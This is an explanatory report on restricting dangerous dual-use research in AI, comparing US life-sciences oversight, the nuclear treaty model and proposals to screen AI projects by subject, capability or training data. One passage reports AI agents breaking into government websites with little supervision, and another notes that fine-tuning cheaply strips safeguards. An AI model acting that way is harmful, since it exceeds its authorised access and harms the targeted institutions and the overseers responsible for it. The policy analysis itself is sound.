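# Restricting dangerous dual-use research within civilian AI programmes

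## What dual-use research in civilian AI is, and the ways to restrict it

Dual-use research is research whose results can serve both legitimate and harmful ends. Governments have long had to deal with it in nuclear physics, chemistry and the life sciences. US policy on the life sciences defines a narrower class, dual-use research of concern (DURC), whose results someone could directly misapply to pose a significant threat with broad consequences. Most AI research serves civilian purposes, but some of it also brings closer systems that could carry out cyberattacks, build much stronger AI or help someone make a biological weapon. Rules that restrict only this research exist mostly as company practice and drafts, and no treaty restricting AI research is in force.

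A hypothetical team at a teaching hospital is building a model that reads chest scans, and finds a training method that reaches the same accuracy with a third of the computing. The method doesn't depend on scans, so a company that trains general-purpose models could adopt it the week the paper appears and build its next model for a third of the cost, or a stronger one on the same budget.

A ban on named dangerous fields would miss this team, because nobody would list chest medicine as dangerous. Adding medicine to the list would stop a great deal of useful work and still not cover the same discovery in a laboratory that studies speech. A ban based on stated intention would also miss this team, whose intention is honest, and a dishonest team could evade it by writing the same sentence in its grant application. The danger depends on how widely the result can be used outside the project that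 produced it, and the team may not know that until the work is nearly done.

Google researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017 as a better way to do machine translation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the transformer cut the operations needed for training by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of average progress.

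A finished system can also be dual-use. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) points out that a system which helps scientists synthesise new drug compounds could also help a terrorist make neurotoxins. In that case the harm comes through people who use the system, whereas the hospital's method does harm through people who copy it. The hospital could keep its scan-reading model secure and still make the method available to everyone by publishing it.

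### Computing power, algorithms and data

AI progress has three inputs: computing power, algorithms and data. Computing power comes from specialised chips, which companies install by the thousand in data centres. Algorithms are the methods, including the design of the network, the procedure that adjusts it and the way the work is spread across many chips. Data is what the model learns from, such as text, images or patient records. Algorithms and data overlap, and Scher and colleagues count the selection and generation of data among the methods of AI development. The important difference for rule-makers is that chips are expensive physical objects made by a few companies, while an algorithm or a dataset can cross a border as a file.

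Developers use computing power for training and inference. Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers (hundreds of billions or more in the largest models) that determine its behaviour. It includes fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on an existing model, which Klyman and Piliero note is a cheap way to remove the safeguards a developer has put in. Inference is running a trained model to get answers, without changing its parameters. A limit on training appeals to civilian users because it leaves existing models in use. However, it comes too late for any model that is already dangerous to run, which would need controls on inference.

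The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, according to the figures that Scher and colleagues use. The speed of computing hardware can be measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, rated at 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. At full rated speed, one H100 would need about 128 years for a run the size of DeepSeek-R1's, and a thousand would need about 47 days. At half the rated speed, which Scher and colleagues assume in their cost estimates, both times double.

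A FLOP total measures how much computation the chips did. It is a poor guide to the capability of the resulting model, because a better method can produce the same capability with less computation, or more capability with the same computation. This kind of improvement is called algorithmic progress. The hospital team's method is an example, and after its publication a FLOP limit that had seemed safe would permit a stronger model than before.

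### The capabilities that the proposals aim at

Most discussions start with biological and chemical weapons, largely because defending against them looks so hard. Scher and colleagues give biological weapons as a possible example of a technology where attack takes few resources and no feasible defence would keep up. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) forecasts that the open release of highly capable models would drastically raise the risk from malicious actors, for instance by helping them develop such weapons. Biological weapons are also among the AI risks that concern both Washington and Beijing, according to *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, a November 2026 report in the Brazilian magazine Veja.

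Cyber capability is highly dual-use, since the same skill finds flaws for defenders to repair and for intruders to exploit. Veja also reports that AI agents from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had broken into websites that included an Australian government portal and several US government pages, and that similar reports about other laboratories followed. An agent here is a model that carries out tasks online with very little human supervision. Scher and colleagues allow that defenders may one day harden all critical infrastructure, but they worry about the period before then, when AI systems can already carry out attacks and the flaws have not yet been repaired.

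The last of the three groups is automated AI research, which is not a weapon. The fear is a loop in which AI systems do the work of AI researchers and produce much stronger systems within months or a few years. Some independent experts cited by Scher and colleagues put the median date for automating AI research between 2028 and 2033. Companies already pursue the early stages openly. In September 2026, OpenAI published an account of how it uses AI to speed up its own AI research. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company's chief scientist was at the same time describing growing dangers and hoping that the industry would slow down. This group is the hardest to write rules for, because an AI system that searches for better training methods would produce many results like the hospital team's, all of them with civilian uses.

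### Five places where a rule can act

Between the first research plan and the finished model there are five points at which a rule can take hold.

- Before the work starts, a review body can read the plan and approve it, refuse it or attach conditions.
- An input limit restricts the materials or equipment that an activity needs, such as enriched uranium or AI chips (hence its other name, a fuel-cycle-style limit).
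- A research limit restricts the research activity itself, whatever equipment it uses.
- A publication rule controls who may read the methods and results.
- An access rule controls who may use the finished system, and with what safeguards.

Most of these restrictions would not stop the hospital team. Its model is small enough to stay below any input limit that allows ordinary medical AI. An access rule would protect the scan reader but would not restrict the method. Prior review would help only if somebody foresaw the discovery, or if the team had to return to the reviewers when its results surprised it. A publication rule could still contain the method while only one group had it, but would also keep a useful medical result from other hospitals. A research limit would apply earliest, but its drafters would have to define the forbidden work so that it included this method without also banning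 many harmless ones. Inspectors would also find it harder to learn what people are thinking about than to count chips.

Writers disagree about how many of these points a rule needs to cover. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants frontier AI development halted, combine input limits with research limits in their draft superintelligence agreement, because capability grows through both chips and algorithms and limiting one would leave the other unrestricted. They concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". Klyman and Piliero would accept controls on computing power but otherwise advise against locking down development, because they think it is nearly impossible to prevent a model's misuse or spread once it exists. They prefer compulsory risk assessments before commercial release, like those for dangerous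 biological research, and agreements about how states behave. Much of the dispute is about whether a research limit can be made narrow enough to tolerate, and nobody has yet tried one on AI.

### The bargain in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970 and with 191 parties, states without nuclear weapons renounce them and accept inspections, and in return the treaty protects their peaceful use of nuclear technology. In the preamble, the parties affirm that the benefits of peaceful applications should be available to all of them. The five recognised nuclear powers keep their weapons but promise under Article I not to transfer them or help anyone else make them. Each state declares how much nuclear material it has and where, and international inspectors visit the declared sites to verify the accounts (Baker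 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*).

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) appeals to people who want to restrict part of AI because it guarantees that a government that gives up the dangerous branch of a technology may keep the useful one. Scher and colleagues modelled the preamble of their draft on the NPT's for this reason. The analogy also has practical appeal. Klyman and Piliero, who are sceptical of it overall, grant that a bomb and a large language model both depend on scarce physical inputs, and that the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's supply of AI computing. Baker adds that nuclear arms control offers more than fifty years of experience with problems an AI treaty would probably share, including how to check companies as well as governments and how to protect secrets during inspections.

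The nuclear analogy is weakest where a dual-use rule most needs it, in separating peaceful work from harmful work. Klyman and Piliero argue that civilian nuclear power has clear limits, because a country can run reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or reprocessing plutonium, and that no comparable line separates peaceful AI from harmful AI. The nuclear line is somewhat less clear than they suggest. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran limited weapons research as well as enrichment. Still, inspectors can measure how enriched a sample of uranium is, while nobody has an equivalent test for the hospital team's paper.

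Another difference is that the NPT let the states that already had nuclear weapons keep them, while a treaty against dangerous AI research would have to bind the United States and China first, since most frontier development happens there. The NPT's record is also mixed, since India, Pakistan and Israel acquired weapons outside the treaty, and North Korea did so after leaving it. Scher and colleagues claim only that precedent shows such mechanisms to be politically and practically possible, not that they would work for AI.

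### Company rules, national law and drafts in late 2026

Voluntary company decisions have so far done the most to stop work. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen security, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. Each company can end its pause when it likes, and neither can count on other companies to do the same. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI complained of making major safety decisions without knowing whether rival laboratories follow comparable standards.

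On 30 November OpenAI proposed shared standards for the industry. They would limit how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with the limits loosening over time, and require companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI favours setting the thresholds using perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, alongside other tests. The proposal gives few details. A capability threshold would catch a general model trained with the hospital team's method even if the training used little computing, which a FLOP limit would not. But it would not stop the method itself from circulating, and companies could compare their perplexity scores only if they tested on the same text.

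National laws restrict some of the inputs to AI research. The United States licenses the sale of advanced AI chips to China, and on 16 November its Commerce Department issued rules restricting remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, which China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). These limits depend on the user's nationality, so they would not affect an American laboratory, however risky its research. A bill introduced in Congress in September, which has not become law, would go much further. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks, and create a cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026).

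At the international level, there are drafts and a dialogue between the United States and China. Scher and colleagues write that the political will for their own draft does not exist. The dialogue began on 25 September 2026, when the White House announced talks with China on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI, and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which differ little. The Chinese text uses "AI" and places the next exchange in November 2026, while the American text has "by November 2026". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and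 competition* (2026).

Presidents Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi asked for coordination to keep AI under human control. Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit there that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports. According to Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the two leaders reached an understanding that no major military operation should begin without human involvement.

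That is a limit on conduct, of the kind Klyman and Piliero recommended in 2024. Their model was the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, which restrained how the two militaries operated near each other and required advance notice of dangerous manoeuvres, but did not restrict the underlying technology. They suggested that governments could adapt the notice requirement to AI incidents or to the start of large training runs. The September channel covers incidents. Neither government has announced a requirement to give notice of training runs, which would inform the other side before the model existed, or any limit on research.

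## How the life sciences review research of concern

The life sciences have reviewed research plans in advance for longer than any other field. Most proposals for reviewing AI research copy the procedure the United States developed for the life sciences, in which the researcher, a university committee and the government funder each examine a project.

In 2004 the US National Academies published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, usually known as the Fink report after its chairman, the geneticist Gerald Fink. Letters containing anthrax had killed five people in 2001, and Congress had responded with laws on who could possess or ship dangerous microbes. The Fink committee was more concerned with the knowledge that experiments produce, which can spread even if the microbes stay locked up. It named seven kinds of experiment that should be reviewed before they began, including work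 that would make a vaccine ineffective or help a microbe spread. It proposed that scientists do most of the reviewing themselves, through their universities' biosafety committees, with advice from a national board. The government created that board, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, in 2005, according to the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017).

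### The dispute over H5N1 influenza

The board's hardest case came in late 2011. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had each altered H5N1 bird flu until it could spread through the air between laboratory mammals. The two researchers wanted to understand how pandemic influenza viruses might evolve, according to the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology. Ordinary H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, compared with perhaps 2.5% in the 1918 pandemic, but it almost never spread between people. A strain that did so and stayed as deadly could have killed many millions.

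Both teams had finished their experiments and submitted papers, one to *Science* and the other to *Nature*. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals print the conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. Its members feared deliberate misuse, and some critics worried as much about an accident if more laboratories began working with the virus. Many influenza researchers wanted full publication, arguing that health agencies needed to know which genetic changes to look for in wild birds. A World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 also favoured publishing in full, partly because nobody had a workable way of sending the details only to the people who needed them.

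On 30 March, after Kawaoka and Fouchier had revised their papers, the board reversed its position, voting unanimously to support publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support publication of Fouchier's. Both had appeared in full by the end of June. In January 2012, influenza researchers had agreed to stop such experiments, which they resumed a year later. The National Academies note that the board's new charter of April 2012 removed its power to review and give guidance on specific experiments.

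By the time the board saw the papers, it could only recommend publishing them, cutting them or suppressing them. A funder that reads the research plan early enough can ask for a different experiment. The US government issued its first policy on research of concern on 29 March 2012, the day before the board's reversal, and within a year it added further conditions on funding. Malakoff and Enserink (2013), in *New U.S. Rules Increase Oversight of H5N1 Studies, Other Risky Science*, call the new rules a direct response to the controversy.

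### Which agent, and which outcome

The 2012 policy formally defined dual-use research of concern (DURC). Research meets the definition only if reviewers can anticipate, on current understanding, that someone could directly misapply the results to threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. "Directly" excludes results that would need much more work before they could hurt anyone. "On current understanding" means that reviewers judge a project by what scientists know at the time. ASPR's *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework*, from the preparedness office of the US health department, contains the full wording.

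A definition that general would leave each laboratory guessing, so the policy put a two-part test in front of it. The first part asked whether the project used any of 15 listed agents and toxins, such as Ebola virus or the plague bacterium. If it did, the researcher asked whether the work could be expected to have any of seven outcomes:

- more harmful effects from the agent;
- weaker immunity, or a vaccine that no longer works;
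- resistance to treatment, or escape from detection;
- greater stability or easier spread;
- a change in the species or tissues that the agent infects;
- a host population that is more susceptible to it;
- the return of an eradicated or extinct agent.

A project was assessed as possible DURC only if it met both parts. For example, laboratories routinely make common gut bacteria resistant to an antibiotic so that they can pick out the cells that have taken up a new gene. Resistance was a listed outcome, but the bacteria were not among the 15 agents, so the work needed no DURC review.

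The agent list made the test quick to apply but left gaps. For example, it included no coronaviruses. In 2014 the government paused funding for certain experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and in 2017 it adopted a separate framework for potential pandemic pathogens. Universities could choose to review work outside the lists, but ASPR notes that federal oversight did not cover it.

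The 2024 *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* merged these rules. Its Category 1 kept the DURC test but lengthened the lists of agents and outcomes. Category 2 covered work that could reasonably be expected to create, transfer or use a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential, even if the starting microbe had no such potential. Only voluntary guidance covered purely computational research.

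### From self-assessment to funding

In January 2025, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most of this research in the United States, set out how it would apply the 2024 policy. West and Bohn (2025) describe the steps in *NIH's Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy on Dual Use Research*.

The principal investigator, the scientist who leads the project, first compares the plan with the lists of agents and outcomes. The investigator has to keep checking the work against the lists as it goes on, because an experiment can produce something nobody planned.

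A university committee, which the policy calls an institutional review entity, then reviews the project. The existing biosafety committee may fill this role. The committee decides whether the project belongs in Category 1, Category 2 or neither, and weighs the risks against the benefits. A project in either category also needs a mitigation plan, which might change the design of an experiment, tighten containment, limit who can handle the samples or settle in advance how the team will describe its results.

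The university sends all this to NIH shortly before an award. NIH must verify the category and approve the plan before the research can proceed, and a Category 2 project also needs approval from a committee at the Department of Health and Human Services. The NIH institute concerned then decides whether to fund the project and writes its conditions into the award. The university reports once a year on Category 1 projects and twice a year on Category 2 projects.

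Under the 2012 policy, as the Federation of American Scientists (2012) summarised it, the government could classify research or stop funding it as a last resort, if milder measures were inadequate. Dual-use research of concern was therefore mostly controlled research, which may go ahead under monitoring. The National Academies say the policies were meant to provide oversight of research that someone could misuse, not to prohibit the research or its publication.

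### The change of course in 2025 and 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect. Gain-of-function research, broadly defined, gives an organism a new or enhanced ability. The order suspended federal funding for the dangerous kind and told agencies to revise or replace the 2024 policy. It also directed them to stop funding risky life-sciences research in countries of concern or without adequate oversight, and allowed for five years' ineligibility for funding, according to a summary by PolicyRisk. The Chinese news site Huxiu reports in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) that the suspension affected 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, and the bacterium that causes it had never been on the list of 15 agents.

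The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July and was released on 28 July. It keeps the seven outcomes of 2012 almost word for word but drops the list of agents. An expected outcome used to trigger a review. Now federal agencies may not fund research with any biological agent if the research seeks, achieves or has "a substantial risk of achieving" one of those outcomes and could have significant negative consequences for society. A footnote extends this to mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of the molecules of life.

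Research that "could potentially" lead to one of the outcomes goes to review. The researcher and the university committee prepare a full risk-benefit assessment, and a single new government-wide body makes a recommendation to the funder, normally within 90 days. The body is called independent, although the funding agencies set it up and government officials sit on it alongside outside experts. It must ensure that the project is not dangerous gain-of-function research. The mitigation plan must therefore now describe how the team will avoid a dangerous result, and the definition expressly excludes a plan for doing the dangerous work safely.

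Research therefore faces refusal if it poses a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome, and review if it has only the potential for one. The policy explains potential as a likelihood that relevant experts would consider non-trivial, which excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. It doesn't define a substantial risk, so a team that expects a one-in-ten chance of a listed outcome can't tell from the text whether to apply for review or abandon the work.

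Whether the rule covers the routine work with gut bacteria now depends on the clause about consequences. With no agent list, a bacterium that can cause disease is a biological agent, and making it resistant to a useful antibiotic is a listed outcome. The work stays outside the rule only if it could not do significant harm to society. Most reviewers would presumably agree that it could not, but somebody now has to make that judgement, which was unnecessary under the old list.

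Researchers must write their own assessment before they apply. If a funded project unexpectedly becomes dangerous, the team must stop it immediately and report it within 24 hours. Institutions that break the rules can lose their current federal funding and be barred from new life-sciences funding for up to five years. Recipients must also accept that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay them, a condition tied to the False Claims Act, the main US law against defrauding the government.

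| | 2012 and 2014 policies | 2024 policy | July 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 15 listed agents and toxins | Longer list for Category 1; pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential for Category 2 | Any biological agent |
| Outcomes | Seven | Wider range | Seven, if they could seriously harm society |
| Usual result | Review and a mitigation plan | Review and a mitigation plan, with departmental approval for Category 2 | No federal funding; review of potential cases |
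| Privately funded work at a federally funded university | Institutional review | Oversight encouraged by NIH but not required | Annual report to the main federal funder |

The new system was incomplete when the policy appeared. The review body was due by mid-October 2026 and the university committees by mid-January 2027. One passage of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue their guidance, and another gives them 180. NIH said in September on its *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page that projects already identified as potentially dangerous would remain paused until it set its own requirements.

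### Private money and computer models

The July 2026 policy bars federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research but does not ban the research itself. A company that takes no federal money can still do it, subject to other laws such as those on possessing dangerous microbes. The policy "strongly" encourages such a company to adopt equivalent oversight and warns that it may otherwise be less eligible for federal money later. The U.S. government concedes in the policy's first footnote that stopping all such research would take new legislation, and leaves a working group to explore the options.

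A university that does receive federal life-sciences money must check all its life-sciences research against the definitions, whoever pays for it. Once a year, it must also report any dangerous or potentially dangerous projects that have other funding. It doesn't have to end them, so a laboratory could in principle lose its federal grant for an experiment and continue it in the same building with a donor's money, as long as the university reported it.

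The policy restricts computational work even less. A team may develop software or use a model to design a new biological agent without breaching the policy, unless the work involves a foreign entity of concern. The restrictions apply once a proposal includes plans to make or modify the agent. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* contrasts this with the AI Action Plan of July 2025, in which the same administration warned that AI could give malicious actors new ways to make pathogens. For now, a group convened by the White House science office will monitor developments where biology and AI meet.

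### What oversight costs, and what escapes it

Seokbeom Kwon of KAIST, a South Korean science and technology university, analysed about 600,000 papers for a study published in *Science* in June 2026. He found that dual-use research had greater scientific impact than ordinary research. According to the Korean newspaper Herald Business, he concluded that stricter American controls put a disproportionate burden on American science while bringing limited security benefits.

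If dual-use papers are unusually influential, a rule that delays or stops them harms science more than the number of affected projects suggests. The conclusion about security is harder to establish from publications, because they can show where research takes place and how widely other scientists use it, but not which accidents or attacks a rule prevented. The newspaper describes dual-use research as work that could threaten national security, a much broader class than the seven outcomes, so a narrow rule on pathogens could do considerably less harm to science.

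One country's oversight may have limited reach. A US funding rule binds only laboratories that want US money, and fewer than 25 countries have formal oversight of dual-use research of concern, according to *The Biosecurity Blind Spot* (Sharma, Singh and colleagues, 2026). A laboratory elsewhere can do the experiment that an American university gives up and publish the results for anyone to read.

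Sharma and colleagues also looked for research of concern on bioRxiv, a server where biologists post papers before peer review. They searched the titles and abstracts of 52,713 papers from 2024 and 2025 for agents, techniques and policy terms from US and international control lists, and found matches in 2,361 (4.5%). The language model GPT-4.1 then scored the 1,000 most recent matches from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria. It scored each paper three times, with the criteria in a different order each time. A paper was flagged if its average score on any criterion was 3 or higher.

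The model flagged 232 of the 1,000. Of these, 114 met the threshold on DURC criteria, 142 met it on criteria for pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, and some met both. If the same share held for all 2,361 papers, about 550 would be flagged, or 1% of the original collection. As a check, the team also scored 500 bioRxiv papers that had not matched the search terms and 500 from another server that mostly carries physics, mathematics and computer science. The average score in both groups was close to zero.

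These checks show that the method can distinguish pathogen research from other subjects, but they are much weaker evidence that it can distinguish dangerous pathogen research from the ordinary kind. A second model gave papers from the screened group an average score of 0.19 across all the criteria, compared with 1.16 from GPT-4.1, so the number of flags depends heavily on which model does the scoring. The consistency of GPT-4.1's scores over three runs reached the usual minimum for tentative findings on eight of the 17 criteria, and the standard for reliable conclusions on none. No large group of human experts checked the scores, and the labels of some criteria differ between parts of the paper. Sharma and colleagues say that a flag shows what information is available, not that anyone could use it to cause harm.

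A review by Gene Godbold and colleagues came to a far smaller number by applying a stricter test. About 20,000 papers in PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, use the phrase "gain of function" in the title or abstract. Only 15 describe experiments that meet the federal criteria for the dangerous kind, according to *Most gain of function research is not dangerous* (2026), an article about the review. Its full title also states that most dangerous research is not called gain of function. A regulator who searched for the phrase would therefore collect thousands of harmless papers and still miss much of the dangerous research. The two counts are consistent because a paper can mention a worrying subject in its abstract without reporting a dangerous experiment.

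### The case against the rules, from both sides

Scientists complained about the burden of review well before the 2026 policy. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) reports that changing policies had delayed or discouraged even lower-risk studies of influenza and coronaviruses before Covid-19, and that researchers whose work might qualify found the process slow and opaque. West and Bohn, who represent research universities and biosafety professionals, expected the 2024 policy to substantially increase the number of projects committees would have to examine. Neither source totals the hours or money involved, so the burden is plausible but hard to compare with the benefit.

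The vagueness of the 2026 policy worries people on both sides of the older argument. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, gave its 2024 predecessor "a grade of A minus" and found it clearer than the earlier rules (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024). He says the new policy's implementation could turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive", as quoted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, believes the policy is meant to chill all research on infectious disease, according to Huxiu. Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) reports that other specialists fear the country will be less prepared for the next outbreak if it gives up carefully regulated experiments.

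Supporters reply that a list precise enough to satisfy researchers will always miss something. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes case-by-case review of the grey areas for this reason, and notes that most of the seven categories go back to the Fink report. The policy also leaves room for developing vaccines and treatments, and lets reviewers weigh such benefits. Case-by-case review is a good answer to the demand for a complete list, but it doesn't help researchers who must sign a statement about a "substantial risk" before anyone has explained the term. The tuberculosis projects suggest that officials will stop work first when they are unsure.

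Other critics think the system catches too little because it trusts institutions to report themselves. In 2022 a team at Boston University experimented with the omicron variant of the Covid-19 virus without first raising the study with the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, part of NIH. The university said that the government had not directly funded the experiment and that it had not produced a more dangerous pathogen. The institute promised to look into it anyway. Gillum and Vogel (2022) see the uproar as a sign that both agencies and universities were struggling to interpret the federal guidance. Whether or not the university was right, it had made the decisive judgement about its own work, and outsiders examined that judgement only after the experiment was over.

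Defenders of institutional review answer that nobody knows the work as well as the institution doing it. ASPR gives this as the reason for putting universities at the centre of the system. Wolinetz (2024), a former head of science policy at NIH, told a Senate committee that the American framework was imperfect but arguably the most rigorous oversight of pathogen research in the world. Local knowledge helps a committee understand an experiment, but the university also gains from the grant and the publications. Barring committee members who have a conflict of interest with the research under review can't remove their employer's interest in it.

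The 2026 policy partly addresses the objection. It requires funding agencies to look for dangerous projects that researchers have failed to declare, and it allows the new body to audit up to 25% of researchers' statements that their work is not of concern. However, the audit is optional, and the policy doesn't say that auditors will visit laboratories or examine notebooks. A researcher who has misjudged an experiment may well have described it in a way that supports the misjudgement, and an auditor who reads only the proposal could easily agree.

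## Applying research-of-concern review to AI projects

A life-sciences reviewer starts with an organism and asks what an experiment might do to it, but an AI proposal describes a network design, a dataset and an amount of computing power, and usually mentions no organism. Applying the life-sciences procedure to AI therefore requires first deciding which projects to review. A rule could select them by subject, by what the model can do in tests, or by the data its developers use.

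Researchers have worked out these options most fully for biological AI models, which learn mainly from data such as genetic sequences and protein structures rather than text. Scientists use them to design proteins or to predict how a mutation will change a virus. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, report that such models have also generated complete genomes for bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 16 of which proved viable in the laboratory. No published study has yet shown the same for a new human pathogen. Hanke, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, write that universities and companies have no legally binding requirement or standard framework for reducing the misuse of biological models.

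### Selecting projects by subject

A rule based on subject matter might send every project on AI and virology to a review committee. An administrator could apply it as soon as a grant application arrived, without any testing. It would catch projects whose purpose is clear from the title, but also many harmless ones, since most biological models so far pose no substantial risk, according to Hanke and colleagues.

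A review triggered by a project's declared biological subject would also miss projects that began with other aims. Chan and colleagues describe a drug discovery model that researchers repurposed within hours to propose tens of thousands of toxic molecules. Developers of general-purpose language models have no biological subject to declare, and neither does a hospital team developing a cheaper training method.

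Naming pathogens would make the rule narrower but suits AI models badly, because a list of agents controls which organisms a laboratory may hold or alter, and a model holds none. A model outputs predictions or sequences, and a sequence may not closely resemble anything on the list. Chan and colleagues cite a language model that designed enzymes about as efficient as natural ones, although some shared only 31% of their sequence with any natural counterpart. A model may also learn a general relationship, such as how changes in a protein affect immunity, and apply it to unlisted viruses.

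*Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025) advises against basing AI tests on lists of pathogens. It acknowledges that lists set clear boundaries that are easy to follow, and would keep them for controlling access to whole organisms.

### Selecting projects by capability

Pannu and colleagues matched each outcome in the 2024 US policy on research of concern with AI capabilities that might bring it about. Nine of the outcomes come from Category 1. They restate most of the seven outcomes of 2012 in more detail and add others, such as creating a new toxin. The matching capabilities include designing proteins that let an animal virus infect people, and designing genetic sequences that work like a known hazard but look different enough to escape standard tests.

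Another four come from Category 2, which covers pathogens with pandemic potential: greater transmissibility in humans, greater virulence in humans, greater immune evasion in humans, and help with making, obtaining or using a potential pandemic pathogen, including an eradicated one. Pannu and colleagues would test for Category 2 first, because a pathogen that spreads can do far more damage than a toxin. When they published the list in May 2025, researchers had fully achieved and validated only one of its examples, generating viral variants that evade immunity.

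A capability rule can cover both a chatbot and a specialised protein model, whatever their developers call them, but it can't be applied until there is a model to test. Biological models are also harder to test than chatbots. Evaluators can give a chatbot a bank of questions, but they have to design computational tasks for a genome model. Checking that a dangerous design works would mean making it in a laboratory and risking an accident, so the US government has asked for harmless "peaceful proxy" tests.

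The measured effect of AI help on novices can depend on the task chosen. Chan and colleagues describe a randomised trial with 153 participants in which language models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks. In a 2026 study of biosecurity tasks done on a computer, novices with AI help were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Both results can be right, but a regulator would set different restrictions depending on which one it relied on.

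A test of a single model can also understate what people can do with it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) reports that experts at a 2025 meeting said biological capability often emerges when users connect several tools. They also complained that tests lag behind models. One participant noted that some research shaping policy in 2025 had appeared in 2024 and used models from 2022.

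### Selecting projects by training data

Controls can start earlier, with the data used to train a model. The developers of two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, left certain viral data out of training, and both models did worse on tasks involving those viruses. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) build on this evidence in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* and propose five Biosecurity Data Levels, with stricter access for data that is more useful for dangerous capabilities.

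| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below, which is the vast majority of biological data | Open, with optional monitoring |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
| 2 | Traits such as host range and stability, in virus families that could cause animal pandemics | Accredited users with hardware keys |
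| 3 | Transmissibility, virulence, immune evasion and resistance to treatment, in virus families likely to infect humans | Approval of each use, in a secure research environment |
| 4 | Enhanced transmissibility, virulence or immune evasion, in virus families likely to cause human pandemics | Pre-screening and the closest monitoring, in a secure research environment |

In a secure environment of this kind, researchers send their code to the data, and only checked results come out. Health researchers already use the method for patient records, for example through OpenSAFELY in England. Nobody has shown that it works for large AI training runs, which would need far more computing power inside the secure area.

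The restrictions would apply only to new data. Removing pathogen data already on the internet would probably be futile and could harm public health, according to a commentary from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. The commentary argues that most of the data needed to train future biological models has yet to be generated.

Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent board to write the classification rules. Scientists would classify their data before collecting it, and a committee would check the classification by a guaranteed deadline. Unlike US policy on research of concern, the rules would also apply to privately funded laboratories. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) contrasts the proposal with the Trump administration's push for speed, which includes a programme to train AI on huge scientific datasets.

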